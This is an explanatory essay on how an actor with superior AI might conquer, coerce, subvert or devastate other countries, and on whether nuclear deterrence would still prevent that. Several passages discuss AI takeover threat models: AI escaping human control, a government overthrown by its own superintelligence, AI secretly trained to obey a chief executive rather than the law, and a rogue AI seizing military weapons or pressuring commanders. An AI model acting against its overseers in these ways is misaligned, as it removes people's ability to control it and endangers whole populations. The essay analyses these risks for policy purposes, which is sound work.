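# AI-enabled attack by a state or group that ignores international norms: the risks of conquest and mass destruction

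## The scenario, the actors and the norms at stake

Researchers in security studies and AI policy have for some years asked what a state or other actor with far more capable artificial intelligence (AI) than its victim could do if it ignored international norms. An international norm is a rule of conduct shared between states, whether written in a treaty or simply expected. Some of these researchers think such an actor could conquer even a country with nuclear weapons. Others think nuclear weapons would still prevent conquest, and worry more about mass killing, or about a war that one state starts because it fears what a rival's AI will soon be able to do. No country has yet suffered an attack of this kind, so the debate relies mostly on theory, the experience of the Cold War and estimates of what future AI could do.

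Most of the scenarios assume AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

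In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes how such an explosion might start. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and once training ends, the developer can run many copies of the model at once. If the model did AI research as well as the best few people in a laboratory, the copies would be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers, all working on a better model. Bengio reports that some experts expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years. A small initial lead could then become a large one before rivals caught up.

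Nobody knows when, or whether, this will happen. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened considerably, according to Rendall and colleagues, and a few writers hold that AGI is already here. The political scientist James Fearon objects to the word "superintelligence". In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition, and prefers to ask what such a system could not do. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Both points seem fair, and together they explain why people who agree on the facts about present AI can disagree so widely about the danger.

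### Four things an attacker might do

Conquest means taking control of another country's territory or government by force or the threat of it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading US AI company, gives an example in *The Adolescence of Technology*: a swarm of millions or billions of autonomous armed drones that could defeat any army in the world.

Coercion changes what the victim's government does but leaves it in place. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND, a US policy research organisation, suggests that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might try to make the other back down by threatening its AI industry. There is no sharp line between coercion and conquest, because a threat can achieve either. A threat that makes a government give up an ally or a policy is coercion, but one that makes it surrender the country is conquest.

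An attacker might also destroy a country without wanting to rule it. Societal-scale destruction is harm large enough to kill much of a population or stop a country from functioning. An engineered pathogen could kill that many people. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a hypothetical cyberattack that stops a country from functioning. A state-backed hacker collective releases an adaptive computer virus into an enemy's financial system, the damage spreads to health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services.

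Subversion works through the victim's own people and institutions, and writers describe a stronger and a weaker version of it. Amodei imagines AI agents that learn about people over years and shape all their opinions, so that a foreign power might take over a country by propaganda and surveillance alone. Fearon expects the weaker version, in which influence campaigns spread distrust until a government and its society can no longer act together. He thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its controller wants. Social media are already a precedent for the weaker version, while the stronger one extrapolates from the hold that chatbots have gained over some of their users.

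Keeping the four apart is useful because nuclear deterrence applies to them very differently. A nuclear-armed state has an obvious moment to threaten retaliation when an army crosses its border, but not when it faces an outbreak of unknown origin or an influence campaign that takes ten years.

### Who the attacker might be

Most writers have a leading AI state in mind, which at present means the United States or China. Amodei ranks the actors that worry him, considering their access to AI, political power and record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third and AI companies fourth. His list covers the use of AI against a government's own citizens as well as against other nations, and he heads an American AI company and argues for denying China advanced chips. His list is still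 one of the few attempts to rank the candidates.

A weaker state might obtain strong AI without being able to build it. Some countries with no leading AI developer host large data centres, often built by foreign companies, and Amodei points out that their governments could seize these and run advanced models on them. Seizing them would not enable such a government to advance the technology, so it would have little or no advantage over the leading states, though it might have a large one over a poorer neighbour.

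AI companies control the models and know best how to use them. But in Amodei's account, they mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what a company would need to do to build the tools of conquest would be illegal or highly suspicious. Companies may matter more as suppliers. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the US government has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI. They add that rivals may see a close link between company and state even where none exists. When Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

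Terrorist groups appear in the literature as a threat of destruction rather than conquest, since they have no means of holding a country. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for "rogue actors". They treat this danger separately from rivalry between great powers, but the two can overlap. Fearon includes groups "ambiguously connected with states" among the likely users of such weapons, and Martin's hackers are one such group.

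Rivals accuse each other of ignoring international norms, but none of these actors describes itself that way. Amodei's essay warns of Chinese AI that could build a totalitarian state and possibly "conquer us militarily". *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a paper China's foreign ministry published in February 2023, accuses the United States of abandoning treaties and putting its domestic law above international law.

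Researchers who study AI and war treat the United States as a possible attacker about as readily as a possible victim. Patell and Guest start from the fear that the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so, and then threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but they think the fear alone could provoke an attack on the United States, and they look for ways Washington could reassure its adversaries. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise hold that the arguments Americans make for a national superintelligence project give China and Russia clear reason to worry. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which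 built the first atomic bombs, to get to AGI first.

### The norms at stake

The broadest norm is the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter. Member states must not use force, or threaten to use it, to take another state's territory or to end its "political independence". The Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack and where the Security Council authorises it. Conquest plainly breaches the ban, and so does coercion by military threat. On the usual reading, a state would also breach it by attacking preventively, because it expects to be weaker later. A government that bombed a rival's data centres out of fear would therefore breach the ban, though the rival might have done nothing unlawful.

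The laws of war, set out in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and later treaties, govern how armies fight, regardless of who started the war. Fighters must not target civilians or launch attacks they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A drone army that killed only soldiers might follow these rules while fighting an illegal war of conquest.

The bans on biological and chemical weapons are the most complete. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids their use in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid member states to develop, produce or stockpile them, and oblige each member to stop people on its territory from doing so. That last duty matters because terrorist groups and companies do not sign treaties.

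The norm against using nuclear weapons rests more on practice than on law. No state has used one in war since 1945, but none of the nuclear-armed states has accepted a treaty that forbids all use, and each relies on the threat of using these weapons.

States have agreed to limits on cyberattacks, but these are not binding. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's institute for disarmament research, traces them mainly to a group of government experts that met between July 2014 and June 2015. Among other things, the experts asked states not to carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that deliberately damage critical infrastructure the public depends on, such as power and water systems. Ten years later, the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* reaffirmed all of the limits, still describing them as "11 voluntary, non-binding norms".

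International norms provide the least protection against subversion. A long-standing rule forbids states to intervene coercively in each other's internal affairs, but propaganda persuades rather than compels, and lawyers disagree over when it counts as coercion. It is also disputed whether any of these norms would restrain an attacker with a large lead in AI.

### Deterrence, with North Korea as the example

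Where norms fail, a country can still try to deter an attack by convincing the attacker that the losses would outweigh the gains. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 per cent of that of the United States, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States could defeat North Korea's army and still lose a city to a North Korean missile. Fearon concludes that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

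This is deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an attack by threatening severe retaliation. It works only if some of the weapons would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used in reply. Those weapons are called a second-strike force, and North Korea can seek one by, for example, moving missiles around on trucks and hiding them. An enemy's answer would be a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable the nuclear weapons before anyone can launch them.

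Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. North Korea would deter by denial if its army were strong enough to stop an American invasion at the border, which it probably is not. Mueller identifies two differences between denial and punishment that matter for AI. A country pays for denial in advance, through hardened sites, spare capacity and better security, whereas it punishes only if the attack comes. Punishment also requires knowing who attacked, which may be unclear after a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. Denial is weaker against attacks that cost almost nothing to attempt, as some cyberattacks do, because an enemy has little reason not to try even when the odds are very poor.

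### RAND's five problems

The most widely used map of the dangers comes from Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, who published a paper in February 2025 on the national security problems that AGI would pose. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put the same list to a US Senate subcommittee that March:

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive weapon, for instance a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind.
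2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, by favouring those who search over those who hide, say, or large numbers over precision. Mitre thinks that adopting a technology well has usually counted for more than inventing it first.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Knowing how to build one is not the same as building it, he grants, though AI that can carry out tasks itself may narrow the gap.
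4. Artificial entities. An AI system might escape human control and pursue aims of its own.
5. Instability. The race for AGI might itself bring on a war, and what leaders believe about a rival's AI could matter as much as what it can really do.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are relevant to conquest and coercion, empowered nonexperts to destruction, and instability to war that starts from fear. Subversion is not listed as a separate problem, but Fearon includes it by extending the problem of nonexperts to cover new ways of undermining a state and social trust. Artificial entities fall mostly outside the subject, because there the attacker is the AI rather than a state or group using it. Rendall and colleagues would object to this exclusion. They call any analysis of the AI race that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete", since a state that rushed to build a superintelligence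 for use against its rivals might be unable to control it.

The sharpest disagreement is over wonder weapons and systemic shifts. Fearon thinks neither is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack, and wants governments to focus more on the risks from nonexperts and, to some extent, from instability. Amodei accepts that nuclear deterrence may well survive powerful AI, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

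## The view that a lead in AI could make conquest possible

The idea that AI could make conquest possible owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". That is a much higher standard than winning a war, because it requires dominating even rivals with nuclear weapons.

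Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive advantage depends on what everyone else has. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. The United States may have come closest to such an advantage between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. But it had only a handful at first, and it is far from clear that it could have conquered the Soviet Union, which had just lost much of its territory and army to Germany and still won the war.

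Conquering a single country usually takes much less. Strong states have often overrun weak neighbours with ordinary weapons, and a state with better AI could do the same. Conquest is harder when the victim or one of its allies has nuclear weapons.

### From a small lead to conquest

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the owners of superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over everyone else, something he thinks the world has not faced since the first atomic bombs. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine" and trace it through the writings of its supporters. It has five steps:

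1. AI speeds up AI research until there is an intelligence explosion. The speed-up has begun. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. That AI will take over the whole job is still a forecast.
2. A small lead grows. The leader's better AI produces still better AI, and rivals fall further behind. This is an assumption. It fails if a rival steals the leader's work, or if shortages of chips and electricity slow the leader down.
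3. The lead yields new weapons and more industry. AI scientists design the weapons and robot factories build them in huge numbers. This is also an assumption, and it depends on how quickly anyone can build and test things in the physical world.
4. The new weapons defeat the victim's forces or bypass them. This is an assumption with some support from past wars.
5. The victim cannot retaliate, because the attacker can find, disable or intercept its nuclear weapons. This is an assumption too, and the most disputed of them.

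The argument also assumes that the AI does what its owner wants. Amadori and colleagues regard this as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect equally fast progress but think people will lose control of the result. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is closer to the second group. According to his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance in November 2026 of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Christiano thinks developers would quite likely be unable to control such systems at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion. If he is right, a government that raced towards conquest might be overthrown by its own AI.

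A country's lead in AI can grow in ability without growing in time. Suppose AI research becomes ten times as fast, and one country is three months ahead of another. Its lead is now worth 30 months of progress at the old pace, which might separate AI that matches people from AI that far exceeds them. But a rival on the same path will still reach the same level three months later. Supporters of the dominance doctrine often make the stronger claim that rivals could never catch up. For that, the leader would have to extend its lead in time as well, for instance by using its AI to design chips that the rival cannot get, or by stopping the rival's programme. Otherwise, the leader has three months to design, build and use whatever it needs for conquest.

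Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. He considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case, the first superintelligences might give their owner a decisive advantage before it had built much with them. They might shut down rival militaries by hacking, direct a small drone swarm that threatened all opposing leaders and their families with instant death, or design a disease for which only the attacker had the cure.

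With more time, Aschenbrenner expects the leader to have both better weapons and more of them. A century of military progress might take less than a decade, and the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, enough to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. His main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared positions, and about as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

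The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can destroy a large army. It is weaker evidence about conquest, since the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, and it is no evidence about the fifth step, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A more recent war shows the same gap between hitting targets and controlling a country. With the help of an AI targeting system called Maven, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research institute GovAI, concludes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that this did not lead to strategic success. Aschenbrenner could reply that Maven is far from superintelligence, so the war is little evidence about the scenario he describes.

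Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably be decisive even against a nuclear power. He suggests that better sensors could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He does not estimate how long each would take or how often it would fail. Whether AI could find and destroy a nuclear force depends on whether its weapons are on submarines, on trucks or in silos. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science, or how much "the many frictions" of the real world would slow the leader down.

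### Two levels of dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the holder's mercy. They suggest that subnuclear dominance could come from next-generation drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would take more, such as sensors that made the ocean "transparent" and exposed submarines, a missile defence that stopped any retaliation, or a "fog of war machine" that deceived an enemy about what was happening.

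Subnuclear dominance requires only the first four steps of the argument, while a strategic monopoly requires all five. A state with subnuclear dominance could conquer countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, which is most countries. It might also coerce a nuclear state over something less than its survival. So even if the last step is wrong, the first four would still describe a serious danger to most countries.

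Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a sole owner of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But technology was only part of the reason the Spanish won. Hernán Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. An attacker with powerful AI might find allies and spread disease too, but then it would not be relying on superior weapons alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to resort to sabotage before anyone gains a strategic monopoly, and their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on this.

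### Amodei's four tools

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The geniuses would be copies of an AI model, working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If one country's military owned them all and no other country had anything equivalent, he thinks it would outsmart the others at every turn, as in "a war between humans and mice".

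Amodei worries about four tools, starting with autonomous weapons. Powerful AI could improve a country's drones, speed up their manufacture and make them harder to jam. The AI could also use drones to follow every citizen around, which would let an attacker hold a conquered country as well as defeat its army. Amodei adds that a drone army would need very few "fingers on the button", whereas a human army needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse an order. Today's drones are a long way from this. Steckler reports that every unmanned system in the war in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot, and that in January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming "overstated".

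The second tool, surveillance, might let a government break into any computer system in the world, read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with it. An occupier could use such a list to find a resistance movement before it had organised. Elsewhere in the essay Amodei is fairly hopeful that defence can keep up with attack in cyberspace, but he explains in a footnote that this holds only when the two sides are equally matched, and that a country with the strongest AI would get through the other's defences anyway.

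The third tool is personalised propaganda, which Amodei thinks could essentially brainwash many or even most people. The fourth is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", named after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany through diplomacy and short wars. It would help its owner make the best use of the other three tools and probably think of new ones. Strategic advice is the least visible of the four, since other countries would have trouble telling whether a rival's diplomacy had improved because of AI.

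All four tools would be useful to a ruler at home, and Amodei describes surveillance and propaganda mainly in that setting. This focus affects his ranking of culprits. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, but he also says that the most likely victims are the Chinese people themselves. A record of repression is better evidence of how a government will treat its citizens than of whether it will invade another country. The United States would come first on AI capability alone, since Amodei ranks China second to it. He also sees a risk from democracies, because their safeguards against abuse depend partly on how many people must cooperate, and AI tools need only a few people to operate them.

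He explains in another footnote why he leaves terrorists off the list. An actor must overcome everyone else to seize power, so the strongest actors are the main concern. Even a weak group, however, can cause destruction if attack is easier than defence.

Amodei argues that a victim's defences, such as its own drones, better cybersecurity and some kind of protection against propaganda, would all require AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Since each generation of AI helps to build the next, he fears that the leader might pull too far ahead for any rival to match it. His argument is persuasive when both sides use the same kind of weapon, as with drones against drones or hackers against hackers, but less persuasive about deterrence by punishment. A country can retaliate without AI as good as the attacker's, as long as some of its missiles survive and someone is willing to launch them.

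### Whether the victim would retaliate

Amodei therefore has to address nuclear weapons separately, and he gives several reasons, some of them technical, for doubting that they would protect their owners. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. It might also run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons to keep them from using the weapons.

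He adds that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda alone might offer no "clear moment" for a nuclear response. If a foreign power slowly gained influence over voters, officials and military officers, no single step would look like an invasion. By the time anyone was sure what had happened, the people with authority to retaliate might no longer want to. Even a well-hidden second-strike force would not help, because the attack would never give its owner a reason to use it.

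Amodei does not say how such a takeover would proceed, and he offers it only as a possibility. Time would be a serious difficulty, because he expects personalised propaganda to work over months or years, and a rival only months behind in AI may catch up before the campaign succeeds. A foreign power would also need access to the people it hoped to persuade, and their government could ban its products, as several governments have done with foreign apps. A ban would be much harder for a country that depended on the attacker's AI for its ordinary work.

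In one footnote, he recommends that nuclear-armed democracies make their nuclear forces more secure, but warns that nobody knows which defences, if any, would work against powerful AI. In another, he considers an attacker that bets its victim will not use nuclear weapons. He says a drone swarm might be worse than a conventional attack but less bad than a nuclear one, and he is unsure whether a government would start a nuclear war to stop it, even if it faced a substantial risk of being conquered. He adds that disagreement between two countries about whether deterrence still worked could itself be destabilising.

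Doubt about whether a nuclear threat is a bluff is older than AI. During the Cold War, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks overran western Europe. Nobody knows whether it would have done so, and the Soviet Union never tested the threat. That is mildly reassuring about drone swarms, since an attacker would have to be very sure that a nuclear threat was a bluff before risking its own cities.

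Amodei's view of what should be done seems to have shifted. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. On 12 September, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), he called on his own industry to slow down. When a reporter asked President Trump the next day whether the industry should do so, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins," which is a fair summary of the dominance doctrine.

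### A company that overpowers states

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, applies the argument to companies in a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of each other in capability. If AI could do AI research as well as people, she thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. The company could then gain power over a state in two ways.

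One way is through other institutions' dependence on a company's AI. Software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws as fast as other AI discovers them, and Cotra expects auditors, police forces and eventually armies to need it for similar reasons. If one company's AI were far ahead, they would all have to rely on it. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive rather than the normal chain of command, the government would be in the same position as one staffed entirely by foreign double agents. The other way is for the company to keep its best AI to itself and use it to secretly develop weapons advanced enough to threaten even the US military.

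Amodei points out that a company building an arsenal would be breaking the law and would attract attention, which makes it hard to develop weapons in secret. A company could avoid this problem if the government came to depend on its AI, because the government would have invited the AI in. Nuclear weapons would not deter the company either, since a government can hardly threaten a nuclear strike on one of its own cities. A foreign state could do the same if it controlled the company whose AI the victim's army depended on. Smaller countries that buy their military AI abroad are more exposed to this than the United States or China.

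Cotra is interested in two remedies. Governments could require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company had exclusive use of the best AI. They could also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that would make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train in a different loyalty. An outside body would need to check compliance with both requirements. These remedies would do little against a hostile government, which makes its own laws and can order its companies to serve it.

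### Steckler's objection

Stories of this kind tend to pass quickly over how clever software would gain physical force. Steckler argued in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (October 2026) that this step is much harder than most of them suggest. He is responding to Cotra, among others, and is writing about rogue AI, meaning AI that acts against the wishes of the people who run it. A rogue AI could take over a military's existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or frighten commanders into standing down. He thinks any single obstacle could be overcome, but that the worst cases are improbable because they require so many unlikely things to happen together.

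Much of Steckler's evidence concerns the equipment armies own. The US military has more than two million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft and tanks that are operated by people and mostly not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. He also does not expect the military to replace this equipment quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command and control systems until 2019.

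Several of his obstacles do not apply when the attacker is a state. A government has its own motives, so the scenario does not require an AI that seeks power. It already has an army and factories, and it can build weapons without hiding them from its own police. It can also frighten another government into giving in, as states have done throughout history.

His point about offline equipment applies to a state as much as to a rogue AI, at least if the state hopes to win by hacking. Aschenbrenner's quickest route to victory, in which superhuman hackers shut down a rival's military, looks doubtful if most of that military is offline. But drones could still attack offline equipment, and propaganda could still reach the soldiers who operate it.

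An army that is slow to adopt AI gives a rogue AI little to take over, but it also has worse defences against a hostile state. The attacker has to adopt AI too before its lead is of military use. Steckler's paper on the US military sorts the obstacles to adoption into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He expects a total war to reduce most of them but not all. A government that planned a conquest could start reducing them years in advance, and one that ignored international norms might dispense with much of the oversight. It would still have to make the weapons work, produce them in large numbers and reorganise its forces to use them. It also could not safely skip testing, since Steckler warns that untested systems endanger the soldiers who use them and that troops will not rely on systems they distrust.

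The industrial obstacle is also greater for some countries than for others. To mass-produce autonomous drones, the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components, and Steckler says these do not yet exist. China would not have that problem, so a country could lead in AI and still be behind in producing drones that use it.

His point about compounding applies to any argument with many steps. If each of the five steps towards conquest had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. At 50 per cent each, the figure falls to 3 per cent. Supporters of the view can fairly answer that the steps are not independent, because AI good enough to invent new weapons would probably also be good at finding submarines, and that an attacker blocked on one route could try another. Both points raise the odds, but by an unknown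 amount. That uncertainty would matter to a government thinking of attacking a nuclear power, since it could lose its own cities even if only the last step failed.

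## The view that nuclear weapons would still prevent conquest

The best-known reply to the dominance doctrine is James Fearon's "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI would not find it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one, mainly because the attacker would be putting its own cities at risk. He means this to hold for superintelligence as well as AGI, so his case does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

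Fearon builds on a point that the economist Thomas Schelling made in 1966. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons changed war more because a country could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than because they are so destructive. For most of history, an army had to beat the defenders before it could sack a city. A country with nuclear missiles can do terrible harm to the winner even if it loses every battle.

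Fearon uses North Korea as an example of a weak state that nuclear weapons keep safe. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but Fearon argues that neither advantage makes an invasion safe, and American superiority has not even persuaded Kim Jong Un to stop building nuclear weapons.

North Korea cannot show that nuclear weapons would be enough on their own to prevent conquest. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and then. Its conventional weapons already threatened Seoul, a danger Fearon mentions in a footnote, and China has had a treaty obligation to defend it since 1961. The wider record supports Fearon's view better, because nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. But few countries have had these weapons, and none has faced an enemy with the kind of lead that supporters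 of the dominance doctrine expect.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between two nuclear-armed countries is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A government about to lose its country would bid very high, whereas its attacker could always withdraw.

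Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, calls this a "balance of nerves" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. He points out that the US has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces. Yet American leverage over Russia is limited, because Russia can raise the risk of a nuclear war over any issue it cares about enough.

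A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why economic growth would not buy conquest. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I a fixed cost of acting. Striking is better than waiting only if:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

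Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 units on the attacker, and ignore the fixed cost. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, victory must be worth more than 900 units to justify it. At 50 per cent it must be worth more than 100, and at 95 per cent only a little over 5. The size of the attacker's economy does not appear in the formula. If economic growth has any direct effect, it probably raises D, the loss from retaliation, since a richer country has more to lose. Better AI makes a strike more attractive mainly by raising π, the chance of success.

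Growth might raise π indirectly, however. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear power has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. If he is right, an economic lead would matter because the leading state could afford the sensors and interceptors that a disarming strike requires. Fearon's political argument therefore depends on the technical question of whether AI could find submarines and mobile missiles, disable command systems or stop nearly every missile in flight. Fearon thinks AI is very unlikely to be able to do any of these reliably enough.

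Even if Fearon is right, the auction that protects a country from conquest could also lead to nuclear war. He expects that risk to rise with how much both sides care about what is at stake, and lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples.

### What intelligence cannot do

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that deterrence fails in a race to AGI, because it assumes that AGI would give its owner "absolute domination" and leave the loser with no credible way to strike back. The conclusion follows from that assumption, but Fearon disputes the assumption.

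Fearon compares debates of this sort to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. One side supposes that AI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, and the other answers that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The first side then supposes that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, or provide a perfect defence against missiles. The other answers that a country facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. The first side then supposes that AI could detect all smuggling, which Fearon says would be a remarkable capability.

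He objects that if people can credit AI with any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats with no defence against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. This is a problem for supporters of the dominance doctrine who want their own country to win the race.

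But Fearon's defender also devises new countermeasures, and some of them would take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry US nuclear missiles. Construction formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up the attacker's research, a defender working at that pace might never catch up. Disconnecting a computer or building decoys is much quicker, so a defender's chance of keeping up depends a good deal on which countermeasures it needs.

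Fearon suggests some limits on AI's powers, though he admits they are loose. One is that AI must obey the laws of physics, so it will not send anything faster than light. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds limits on how fast a computer can run, how much information can fit in a given space and how much energy it takes to erase information, and concludes that superintelligence would be "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful". This is surely right, but it does little to show whether AI could make conquest possible, since no law of physics guarantees that a submarine will stay hidden.

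Random choice also limits what an AI can predict. If a general chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. The crew of a missile truck could choose its next hiding place in the same way. But an attacker that can see where the truck is now does not need to predict where it will go.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues more generally that a very intelligent AI is less likely to break a limit than to undermine the assumptions behind it. Codebreakers have done this before. A one-time pad is a cipher that nobody can break as long as its key is random, secret and used only once. In the 1940s the Soviet Union mistakenly reused some of its keys, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 secret messages.

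Missing information is the limit that bears most directly on conquest. A disarming strike would happen once, in conditions nobody had met before, and an enormous number of things would have to go right. By contrast, the operators of an air traffic system, which is also complicated, can test it and correct their mistakes. AI could probably improve simulations of a strike, but with no real strikes to compare them with, a leader would have trouble telling a good forecast from a badly misleading one. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A leader might doubt the AI even if it were right, but that is less reassuring if the leader had seen it proved right about everything else for years.

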